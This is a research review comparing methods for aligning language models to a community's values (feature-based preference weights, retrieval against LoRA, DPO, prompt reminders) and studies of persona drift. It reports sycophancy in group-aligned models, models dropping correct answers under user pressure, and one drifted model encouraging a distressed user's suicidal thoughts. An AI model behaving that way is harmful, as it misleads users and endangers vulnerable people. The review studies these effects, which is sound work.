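Shenfeld and colleagues also tried their method on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two replies to 30 questions. The software used the first 15 choices to learn how much weight each volunteer gave each feature. In the other 15, the volunteers preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's standard one 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 77 percent). The features came from simulated users who differed in tastes such as formality and length. The result therefore shows that a few comparisons can capture how someone likes a reply to sound,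 but it doesn't show that they can capture how a group would settle a dispute.

### FaST: features from a questionnaire

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for other people's choices by having a language model propose the features. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible replies, and proposes 20 features, such as how humorous a reply is. It doesn't see anyone's choices.
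2. A small model scores every reply from 1 to 5 on each feature.
3. The user picks a favourite reply to each question, and the software finds the 20 weights that best explain the choices.
4. The assistant writes several new replies to each question, the software ranks them using the weights, and the assistant trains on the ranked replies.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of simulated users. Ten fantasy characters each chose between three actions in a series of situations, and eight users each chose between four explanations of everyday topics. The software learned from 64 choices per character and 50 per user. The table shows how often each method, using Phi-4-mini (a small model from 2025), then predicted the favourite among new replies.

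| Method | Characters' actions | Users' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| All the choices in the prompt | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| Preference model trained with LoRA | 60.2% | 71.4% |
| Fully trained preference model | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| FaST's 20 weights | 69.4% | 75.3% |

Accuracy for the explanations held up with as few as 16 choices. Finding the weights for all eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor.

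The characters' actions are a better guide for a community than their explanations, which differed only in style. Grog, an aggressive barbarian, had only unsuitable actions to choose from. A judging model rated how well his choices suited him at 2.87 out of 5, compared with an average of 3.46 for all the characters. After training, the assistant wrote new actions for Grog that scored 3.30. A community whose values differ from the model's defaults may face the same problem, because the model's first drafts may all be slightly wrong for it. But GPT-4o both wrote the options and made the choices in these tests, and real members would be less consistent.

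FaST's features are written as sentences, so members can read them and see when one is missing. The co-operative could add "Does the reply keep the complainant's identity secret?" and have the small model score it like the others. Members would still need to check those scores, because the model may wrongly score a reply that identifies someone through a phrase like "a nurse on the third floor."

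### Learning from other groups

An early method for groups was *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023). It adds a small separate network to a language model and trains it on surveys of many groups. In each round of training, the network receives some of one group's answers and predicts the rest. A new group then supplies a few answers, and the network predicts the group's other answers without further training.

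Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 demographic groups in the United States and on 14 countries, using Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B, two models from 2023. With 15 or 20 examples from each new group, its predictions scored 7.1 percent higher than the next best method's for the American groups and 8.4 percent higher for the countries. For the American groups, putting the same examples in the prompt led to worse predictions than giving the model no information about the group.

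Each of those 15 or 20 examples records how a whole group of survey respondents divided over a question. If 300 members of the co-operative each answered 15 questions, the resulting 15 examples would summarise 4,500 individual answers. The tests used only multiple-choice questions, so they show that the network could recognise a group's opinions, but not that it could help a model write a suitable reply.

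In *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, October 2026), participants share a starting point for training rather than a list of features. Each participant has 20 examples and its own priorities, such as safety over helpfulness. The software first groups participants whose training would push a model in compatible directions. The members of each group train on their own examples, and a server combines the resulting changes into shared starting weights. Each participant then fine-tunes those weights on its own 20 examples.

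A first test with 15 participants measured how well the models covered the possible trade-offs between helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The score was 0.728 with training alone and 0.820 with the shared start. The main tests used two small models from 2024, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, on two datasets. The table shows the average scores from a separate preference model, weighted by each participant's priorities.

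| Model and dataset | Best of six other approaches | Shared start |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Fed-ChatbotPA | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen, Fed-ChatbotPA | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The participants differed only in how they ranked two or three general qualities. Housing co-operatives would also have subjects such as arrears and noise in common, which might make a shared starting point more useful, but no one has tested this.

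### What each method needs from others

The small number of examples is only the community's share of the data. The next table shows what else each method needs.

| Method | From other people | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Nothing, unless it uses a sparse autoencoder | Downloadable weights |
| Factored preference model | Thousands of comparisons that identify who made each | Any model, if it only ranks drafts |
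| FaST | A strong model to propose features | Downloadable weights for the last step |
| Group Preference Optimization | 9 to 18 other groups' answers to similar surveys | Access to the model's internal representations |
| Shared starting point | Other groups willing to train together | Downloadable weights |

Luo and colleagues used autoencoders that others had published for their two models. Training one from scratch would arguably cost more than LoRA fine-tuning, so a co-operative whose model has no published autoencoder should average the activations directly.

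For a shared preference model, the number of people in the pool matters more than the number of comparisons each one makes. Barreto and colleagues proved a limit on how far a model's error on new people can differ from its error in training. With a fixed number of people, that limit never falls to zero, however many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different person. Ten co-operatives that each contribute many comparisons would therefore be a poor substitute for a large and varied pool.

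### Whether the weights help with real people

Factored models have succeeded mostly with simulated users, whose preferences are consistent by design. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for the same benefit in two large public collections of real choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. They gave everyone a common set of weights, then added an adjustment for each person.

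The adjustments did not help. In Community Alignment, removing them changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though half of the 200 people had made at least 225 comparisons. The researchers then fitted adjustments for 60 new people from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons each. Using five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and using more never raised it above that of the common weights. The common weights were about 3 points more accurate than the original preference model, including for people whose choices were not used in training.

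The method could find individual differences when the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with half the people for it and half against. Accuracy rose from 54 to about 83 percent. The researchers accept that real preferences may be weaker, or take a form their method can't detect.

Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the published code of LoRe, an earlier factored method. The code stored preferred replies as ordinary text but rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the preferred reply by its punctuation. When they corrected the error, accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98 percent to 59 percent.

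These results concern individuals answering general questions. A community may differ more clearly from everyone else, because its members have agreed on some norms and a panel's verdict is less erratic than one person's choice. Still, the co-operative should not assume that its own weights are better than the common ones. It can fit its weights on pairs of replies from 160 of its steering cases, then compare them with the common weights on the other 40. If the two do about equally well, the common weights are the safer choice, because existing factored methods don't indicate how uncertain a person's fitted weights are, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out.

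## What direct comparisons of the methods show

The co-operative could use its 200 steering cases with almost any of these methods. To find out which method uses them best, a study has to try several on the same task and keep something equal, but it can't keep everything equal. Suppose two versions of the assistant use the same 160 cases, at 150 tokens each. One reads them all before every answer, which adds 24,000 tokens per question. The other trains on them for three epochs, which takes 72,000 tokens once. By the fourth question, the first version has processed more tokens than the second, although both have the same examples. Some published comparisons equalise the examples, while others equalise the tokens, the model or the cost, and this explains some of their disagreements.

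### Recognising what a community values

*VASTU* tested how well models recognise the comments that an online community values. It used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities about gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. A comment counted as valued if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was in the top 5 percent for its community, and as not valued if its score was in the bottom 70 percent. The researchers left out comments in between. Each community supplied up to 2,500 comments of each kind, 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing.

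The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen valued comment higher than a randomly chosen comment that isn't valued. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. A model with an AUROC of 0.74 would score the valued comment higher in about 74 of 100 such pairs.

| Method | Model | Examples | AUROC |
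|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | GPT-4o | None | 0.58 |
| Prompt with labelled comments | GPT-4o | 3 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with a community description and the preceding comment | GPT-4o | None | 0.62 |
| LoRA | Gemma 3 4B | Thousands | 0.65 |
| LoRA with the same description and preceding comment | Gemma 3 4B | Thousands | 0.71 |
| Encoder trained on all 15 communities | ModernBERT | Up to 60,000 | 0.73 |
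| Encoder trained on one community | ModernBERT | Up to 4,000 | 0.74 |

An encoder is a language model that classifies text but doesn't generate it. Qwen3 4B, the other model trained with LoRA, scored 0.64 to 0.70. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 0.53 to 0.57, so longer reasoning did not help.

Training an encoder on one community's comments worked slightly better than training it on comments from all 15 communities, even though the larger set included the smaller one. Communities differ in what they reward. Polite and supportive language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in the advice communities, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics.

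With plain prompts, the general-purpose models rejected over 80 percent of the comments that communities valued. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often dismissed short, witty or mildly profane comments as low effort and dismissed gaming in-jokes as irrelevant. Asking a model to reason first, or to consider a standard list of human values, cut the rejection rate by almost 30 percentage points.

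Some of this strictness may come from the question in the plain prompt, which was whether a comment was in its community's top 5 percent. A model that interpreted this literally would answer yes for very few comments, but half of those in the test were in the top 5 percent.

Strictness also lowers the prompted models' AUROC, because they answered only yes or no, while the encoders gave probabilities. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of valued comments the model accepts and the share of other comments it rejects. Suppose a model's internal scores for the two kinds of comment form overlapping bell curves of equal width and would give an AUROC of 0.70. If the model accepts only a fifth of the valued comments, its measured AUROC falls to 0.57. GPT-4o may therefore be better at recognizing what these communities value than its AUROC indicates.

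*VASTU* compared prompting and training using different models and different numbers of examples. Prompts contained at most three labelled comments, while training used thousands, so the results don't show what either method would achieve with 300. It is also unclear how many comments the LoRA models were trained on, because the paper describes training them on each community's own comments but its list of limitations leaves community-specific LoRA to future work. *VASTU* did not test Gemma or Qwen without training, so the gain from LoRA is unknown.

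The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and none of the models is from 2026. Upvotes depend on when a comment appears and how many people see it, as well as what members value. The result is most relevant to a forum that has thousands of past votes and wants to pick out good posts. The co-operative has far fewer verdicts, and its assistant has to write answers.

### Retrieval against fine-tuning

Studies that adapt models to individuals compare methods more fairly, because they usually test each method with the same model and the same personal history. Many use LaMP, a public set of tasks based on people's writing and choices. In one task, the model picks which of two papers a researcher cited, given the researcher's earlier publications. In others, it tags a film as a particular person would or writes an email subject line in that person's style.

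Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested the two methods on seven LaMP tasks using FlanT5-XXL, an older model with 11 billion parameters. Retrieval added four items from a person's history to each prompt, while fine-tuning used the whole history to train a separate LoRA add-on for each person. Histories averaged between 16 and 205 items, depending on the task, which is about the size of the co-operative's file.

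Retrieval improved results by 14.92 percent on average, LoRA by 1.07 percent, and the two together by 15.98 percent. For citations, where random guessing is right half the time, accuracy rose from 50.2 percent to 67.2 percent with retrieval but only to 50.6 percent with LoRA. For film tags, accuracy rose from 35.9 percent to 43.0 percent with retrieval and to 36.0 percent with LoRA.

Two details of the method favoured retrieval. The 14.92 percent gain comes from a system that chooses the best of several search techniques for each question. With ordinary keyword search, the average gain works out at about 8 percent. LoRA also had unsuitable training material for some tasks. For citations, the model was trained to write an abstract from a title but tested on choosing between two papers. The co-operative would make the same mistake if it trained a model on committee minutes and expected it to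 answer members' questions.

Salemi and Zamani found that LoRA helped more when people had longer histories, and they recommend retrieval for people with little data. Their experiments took over 10,000 hours of GPU time, and LoRA needs another training run for each new person. Retrieval needs no training, but it makes every answer slower.

### When nothing in the history fits

Retrieval depends on finding a relevant case. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when there isn't one by keeping only the 100 items in the person's history least similar to each question. They used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and retrieval added one item to the prompt. In the table, the citation score is accuracy, and the other two scores measure how many words the model's text shares with the person's own.

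| Task | No history | Retrieval, full history | Retrieval, irrelevant history | LoRA, full history | LoRA, irrelevant history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.626 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Paper titles | 0.476 | 0.505 | 0.475 | 0.519 | 0.493 |
| Tweets | 0.527 | 0.571 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.528 |

With irrelevant items, retrieval did no better on paper titles than the model without any history, and slightly worse on citations. LoRA kept all of its advantage on citations and some of it on titles. A person's habits may show up across their history even when no single item resembles the question. But retrieval beat LoRA on tweets even with irrelevant items.

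These differences are small in absolute terms. The citation test had only 123 questions, of which the model got 81 right without any history, 77 with irrelevant retrieval and 84 with LoRA.

LoRA did much better here than in Salemi and Zamani's experiments, probably because Tan and colleagues tested it under favourable conditions. They chose the 100 people with the longest histories, which averaged between 56 and 960 items depending on the task. They had also trained the model on each task beforehand, using thousands of examples from other people, so each person's add-on only had to learn how that person differed. A single co-operative has no such pool of examples from other people.

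The co-operative can run a similar test by removing every noise case from the store and the training data, then checking how the assistant decides those cases with each method. The results would indicate how the assistant might handle a topic that none of its cases mention, such as doorbell cameras.

### Newer comparisons

*Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the comparison on six LaMP tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. Neither method was better overall. LoRA was clearly better at tagging films, with 67.9 percent accuracy against 59.8 percent for the best version of retrieval. It was also better at predicting how many stars someone would give a product, with an average error of 0.22 stars against 0.38. Retrieval was slightly better at writing paper titles, and the two were nearly equal on citations.

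Combining the methods did not always improve accuracy. Adding retrieval to the LoRA model lowered its accuracy on film tags from 67.9 to 54.2 percent, so a co-operative that trains an add-on should test it with and without retrieved cases.

Cao and colleagues also tested a method from *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025), in which a separate network generates an add-on from a written profile of the person. The generated add-on beat a LoRA add-on trained on the person's own history in four of the six tasks. Cao and colleagues' own method, which stores each person's preferences as a short learned input to the model, did at least as well as every method in their main comparison. Both methods rely on training with many other people's data, so a community could use them only if someone had already done that training for similar communities.

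In *Fast and Accurate*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reason why neither method always wins. In October 2026, they grouped people by how concentrated their histories were. To measure this, they converted each item in a person's history into a vector, found the most densely packed point, and calculated how similar the other items were to it. They compared the methods on Llama 2 7B, with ten people in each group.

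| Task | History | LoRA | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | Most scattered | 52.7% | 59.4% | 57.8% |
| Film tags, accuracy | Most concentrated | 68.0% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| Paper titles, word overlap | Most scattered | 46.2 | 48.2 | 47.3 |
| Paper titles, word overlap | Most concentrated | 50.1 | 49.8 | 50.5 |

Retrieval was better for people with scattered histories, but LoRA caught up as histories became more concentrated. The length of the history hardly affected which method did better. This seems to conflict with Salemi and Zamani's finding, but both results may hold, because LoRA could gain from more data without overtaking retrieval.

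Yang and colleagues then combined the methods by training on the most typical items and leaving the rest for retrieval. They trained on 30 percent of the items for the most scattered histories and 80 percent for the most concentrated. The combination beat the other methods in every group. They had chosen the percentages using the same test questions, which biases the result in its favor, but the combination also did best on four other tasks with the percentages already fixed. It was also faster because it skipped retrieval for typical questions. For one person, the average answer took 0.93 seconds with the combination and 1.78 seconds with ordinary retrieval.

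The co-operative could measure concentration separately for noise, privacy and arrears before it trains anything. If most arrears cases involve members a month or two behind, an add-on might learn the pattern. If the privacy cases range from laundry bookings to medical records, retrieval is probably safer.

None of these studies shows how well LoRA could perform, because its settings varied so much between them. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for 3 epochs, while Salemi and Zamani used 0.0005, 50 times as high, for 50 epochs. Yang and colleagues' rate is well below the usual range for LoRA, so the model may have learned too little, while Salemi and Zamani's 50 epochs on a short history could have caused overfitting. For a community with 160 cases and no specialist, retrieval has the advantage of far fewer settings to get wrong.

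### Steering by prompt, demonstrations or preference pairs

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to make a model share a group's opinions and checked whether the model became more sycophantic. They steered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters toward 13 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, women and people who had never married.

The training data came from opinion survey questions whose most common answer differed among the groups in a category, such as women and men. Another model turned each question into a chat message and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In each preference pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different one.

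Each group's 13,500 to 28,170 pairs came from only 450 to 939 survey questions, with 30 pairs per question. The group itself contributed only one majority answer per question, based on more than 30 people, so its contribution was closer to the co-operative's file of verdicts than it looks from the number of pairs.

For each group, the researchers trained one LoRA add-on to imitate only the preferred replies. They trained another on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one while discouraging large departures from the original model. The prompted version had only one line about the group, such as "Political leaning: Democrat", and no examples.

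On 265 new questions, the unsteered models favoured the group's most common answer 40 percent of the time, averaged over all models and groups. The prompt raised this to 41 percent, demonstrations to 45 percent and DPO to 47 percent. Raghavendra and colleagues had found that demonstrations work best below 1,000 examples, but every group here had far more pairs than that.

The comparison used a weak prompt. Its one line described the person asking the question but did not tell the model to answer for that person's group or explain what the group believed. The co-operative's two pages of rules would give a model much more guidance.

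The same amount of training also helped some groups more than others. With DPO, agreement rose by 13 points for Democrats and 7 for Republicans, and by 9 points for women and 3 for men. A community can't assume it will get the average gain, especially if its views are far from the model's defaults.

### Does a group-aligned model become more deferential?

Training a model to give the answers a group prefers might also teach it to please whoever is asking. Zhao and colleagues tested this with questions unrelated to the groups' opinions. In one test, the user either suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or doubted the right one. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost as a result, averaged over the 13 groups.

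| Model | One-line prompt | Demonstrations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.4 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.3 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.4 | 11.9 | 4.2 |

Compared with the prompt, training on demonstrations made three of the four models easier to mislead, and DPO made all four slightly easier to mislead. In another test, the user replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" OLMo abandoned correct answers about twice as often after training on demonstrations as it did with the prompt, while Llama abandoned them less often.

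The effects also depended on which group's answers the models were trained on. The researchers showed the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. DPO on Republicans' answers made all four models less affirming toward the posters, while DPO on Democrats' answers made three of them more affirming. Yet the models trained on Democrats' answers gave up fewer correct answers when the user challenged them.

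So group alignment did not make the models more deferential in general. Many of the changes it did cause went in opposite directions, so an overall score would have hidden them. Nine of the 52 models trained with DPO would have looked almost unchanged by that score, even though at least one of each model's seven measures had shifted by more than a standard deviation.

Some apparent deference to the user may be a change of opinion. In one post, an employee had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital. The model trained on Democrats' answers defended him, and the one trained on Republicans' answers stressed workplace rules. The first may have sided with him because it had learned to put family before work, rather than because he was the one asking. Factual questions avoid this problem, since the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

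The co-operative should therefore test sympathy and resistance to false claims separately. An assistant that has learned to be lenient should be kind to a member in arrears but still reject a false claim that the committee has cancelled the debt. Each model in the experiment was trained only once, so some of the differences between groups may be due to chance.

### What a prompt is worth in examples

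Knowing how many examples its rules are worth would tell a community how much writing the rules save. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, tried to calculate how many examples a prompt is worth on ordinary language tasks. They fine-tuned a pretrained model in two ways. In one, they added a new output layer to choose between the possible answers. In the other, they expressed the task in words, so that the model could answer with words already in its vocabulary.

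They repeated both kinds of training with different numbers of examples and drew a curve of accuracy for each. For any level of accuracy a that both curves reach, the prompt saves the difference between the numbers of examples they need. The prompt's worth is the average saving over the range of accuracy that the curves share:

worth = 1/(a_max − a_min) × ∫ [n_without(a) − n_with(a)] da

Suppose the co-operative trains its assistant on demonstrations, both with and without its rules in the prompt, and measures adherence each time.

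| Matches out of 100 | Demonstrations needed without rules | Demonstrations needed with rules | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 74 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 78 | 160 | 80 | 80 |

The rules save an average of 60 demonstrations. If each demonstration takes half an hour to write, the rules would have saved 30 hours of writing. But if the rules alone produced 82 matches and training without them never got past 80, the two curves would have no level of accuracy in common, and we couldn't calculate how many demonstrations the rules replace.

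Le Scao and Rush found that a prompt was worth hundreds of examples on average. It helped on nearly every task, but had no clear advantage on one that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Both versions of the model were fine-tuned, so the result measures how much a good description of the task adds to fine-tuning. It doesn't measure what a system prompt achieves without training, though people sometimes read it that way. The tasks also had agreed correct answers, unlike many disputes between neighbours.

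Most newer curves cover one method at a time. In *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025), the quality of personalised text rose most as the number of retrieved items went from zero to three, then levelled off, though a single item slightly lowered one measure on a dataset of music reviews. In the earlier experiment with film reviews, LoRA's accuracy was still rising between 128 and 256 examples. These two curves can't show where one method overtakes the other, because the tasks and models differ.

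The co-operative could find that point by extending its test of longer prompts to retrieval and LoRA, with the same base model and test cases for all three. It should use several random selections of cases at the smaller sizes, since one unusual set of 20 could make a method look much better or worse than it is.

### The methods side by side

The results in the table use different scales, so a bigger improvement in one row doesn't mean a better method. PALMS is the experiment that trained GPT-3 on 80 texts.

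| Method and study | Examples from the group or person | Result | Model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles, *MedConstBench* | None | Fairness rose from 1.36 to 1.53 out of 2 | Ten downloadable models | Answers to medical dilemmas | A community's own verdicts |
| Cases in the prompt, *VASTU* | 3 | AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.60 | GPT-4o | Recognition | More than three cases |
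| Retrieved precedents, Chen and Zhang | 15 per question | 21 to 33 points above guidelines in four of five groups | GPT-4 Turbo | Recognition | Written answers |
| Retrieval, Salemi and Zamani | 4 per question | 14.9% better | FlanT5-XXL | Matching one person's choices and writing | Groups |
| LoRA, Salemi and Zamani | 16 to 205 on average | 1.1% better | FlanT5-XXL | Matching one person's choices and writing | Groups |
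| LoRA, *VASTU* | Thousands | AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71 | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B | Recognition | A few hundred cases, and the untrained models' scores |
| Demonstrations, PALMS | 80 | Ratings of political answers rose from 2.38 to 3.58 out of 5 | GPT-3 | Answers in line with the researchers' positions | Current assistants |
| DPO, Zhao and colleagues | 450 to 939 majority answers | Agreement rose from 40% to 47% | Four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | Opinions on survey topics | Decisions in specific cases |
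| Synthetic documents, Brazilek and Tidmarsh | One short statement | 55.7%, against 44.8% for unrelated documents | Llama 3.1 8B | Answers about animals | Values that members dispute |
| Steering vector, Luo and colleagues | 50 | F1 for hate speech rose by 15 points in one model and fell by 15 in the other | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Recognition | A community's verdicts in written answers |
| Preference weights, *FaST* | 64 choices | 69% correct, against 33% for guessing | Phi-4-mini | Predicting simulated characters' choices | Real groups |

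## How long the steering lasts

Most of the studies so far measured a method's effect once, soon after the researchers set it up and usually on a single question. The co-operative also needs its assistant to follow members' values in the twentieth message of an argument, after someone trains the model on something else, and after a newer model replaces the current one. A method can work well in one of these situations and badly in another.

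| Method | Long conversation | Further training | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or fixed cases in the prompt | Can lose influence | Text stays, but the model may apply it differently | Text carries over, but needs retesting |
| Retrieved cases | New ones arrive with each question | Store stays, but the model may use it differently | Store carries over, but needs retesting |
| LoRA and other fine-tuning | No text to lose influence, but a trained manner can still shift | Later examples can overwrite it | Needs retraining |
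| Steering vector | Software adds it again at every word | May no longer fit the model | Needs recalculating |

### Drift within a conversation

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots keep following a system prompt. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. To test one copy at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own prompt as the rounds went on and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt. Both models date from 2023, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

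*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift in newer models and much longer sessions. Volunteers donated 57 recordings of real work with AI agents, mostly programming. The researchers copied a session up to a certain point, asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length. One model replied that it had no preferences after the meaningless text, but chose Python after the real session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to an assistant's usual manner.

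In the main comparison, 23 models read the same session, with 1,242 user messages. Seventeen of them scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the meaningless text. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 0.83 points and Claude Opus 4.1 hardly at all. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 barely changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, made almost no difference.

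Ding and colleagues then inserted a reminder of about 78 tokens, which brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. The reminder described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included one example of a correctly formatted answer, so it partly showed the models how to answer the test questions. On several other formatting tasks, a placebo that didn't mention the assistant's character worked just as well, so the reminder may act as a general reset.

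The measured drift also depended on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average shift of 0.165 points in Claude Sonnet 5, but five judging models disagreed even about the direction. *CONTEXTECHO* measured the assistant's default manner, which is closer to how it sounds than to what it decides, so a model that admits to liking Python may still keep a complainant's name secret. The paper did not test any community's values.

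### Whether drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2 7B in conversations of 8 to 10 turns. In one task, a model had to write formally and in exactly three bullet points while the user pressed harder and harder for a chattier style. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight.

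At each turn, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next words with those from GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference. They called the difference D and fitted a line to its changes:

change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, D tends to rise when it is below −a/b and fall when it is above, so it settles at that level. For example, if a is 4 and b is −0.2, D settles at 20. A D of 10 rises by 2 in the next turn, and a D of 25 falls by 1. The estimated settling level for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6.

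This is weaker evidence for a stable level than it seems. Measurements that fluctuate at random around an average also give a negative b, and a ten-turn test can't show what happens after fifty turns. Comparison with GPT-4.1 is also only an indirect measure of whether the customers follow their goals. But a separate judging model rated the customers as staying closer to their goals after reminders, so the reminders probably helped.

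### Competing explanations

Li and colleagues suspected that drift happens because the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. A model's attention spreads a total weight of 1 across all the earlier tokens. If it spread the weight evenly, the co-operative's 1,300 tokens of rules would get half of it after 1,300 tokens of conversation and a tenth after 11,700. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the researchers instead saw the weight on the system prompt stay nearly level during each reply and drop sharply between replies.

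The researchers acknowledge that a simultaneous fall in attention to the prompt and obedience to it doesn't prove that one caused the other. They also found that artificially increasing attention to the prompt helped models follow it while harming their other abilities less than two alternative methods did. This makes it more plausible that falling attention reduces obedience, but only for models of that generation.

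Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, point to the subject of the conversation instead. They found a direction in the activations of three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) that indicates how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character. The models stayed close to that character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's nature.

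The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position along this direction, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A reply's position seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. These results are also correlational, and the latest message depends on the earlier conversation.

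The early, steady shift in *CONTEXTECHO* doesn't fit a slow loss of attention. But the two explanations may apply to different things. Li and colleagues tested instructions in the prompt, while the later studies tested a character that developers had trained into the models.

If drift depends on the subject of the conversation, the co-operative should worry more about a member who fears losing her home than about a long exchange on booking the laundry room. Lu and colleagues report one simulated conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's thoughts of suicide. The co-operative should therefore run its crisis test both as a single message and as a long conversation. The researchers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, without lowering scores on ability tests, by keeping the activations within their normal range. But they tested this on prompts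 that asked the model to play a harmful character. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

### When to remind the model, and of what

In September 2026, Leins, Haase and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder on newer models in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) talking to a friend about the school day. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. A falling score meant that the model playing the student was losing its assigned character.

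Some conversations had reminders at three fixed points. In others, the software gave a reminder only when the score had moved far enough from its starting value. The reminder was either two general sentences or the full description of the student. In a further version, another model wrote a specific correction for the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong.

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
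|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 | 7.6 | None |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the models of the rules only when they drifted was not significantly better than reminding them on a fixed schedule. It also did not save any reminders, because the models drifted often enough to trigger three to five per conversation. The co-operative can therefore repeat its rules at regular intervals and do without drift-detection software.

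The specific corrections worked best, but the model that wrote them had access to the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so the corrections were partly tailored to the measure. A committee could still use the idea by reminding the assistant of the specific rule a member is pushing it to break. If a member keeps asking who complained, "Complaints are confidential, even if a member says the committee has agreed" may work better than a general reminder to follow the rules.

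Each reminder applied only to the next reply. When reminders repeated the full description on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points between ratings with a reminder and fell by 5.2 points between ratings without one. Part of that fall came at the start of the conversation, before any reminders, but the effect of a reminder clearly wore off quickly. Adding the co-operative's rules to each of a member's ten messages would take 13,000 tokens in total, and more if the software keeps the old copies in the conversation. Retrieval adds relevant cases to the prompt with every question, so it may work like a reminder, but none of these studies tested that.

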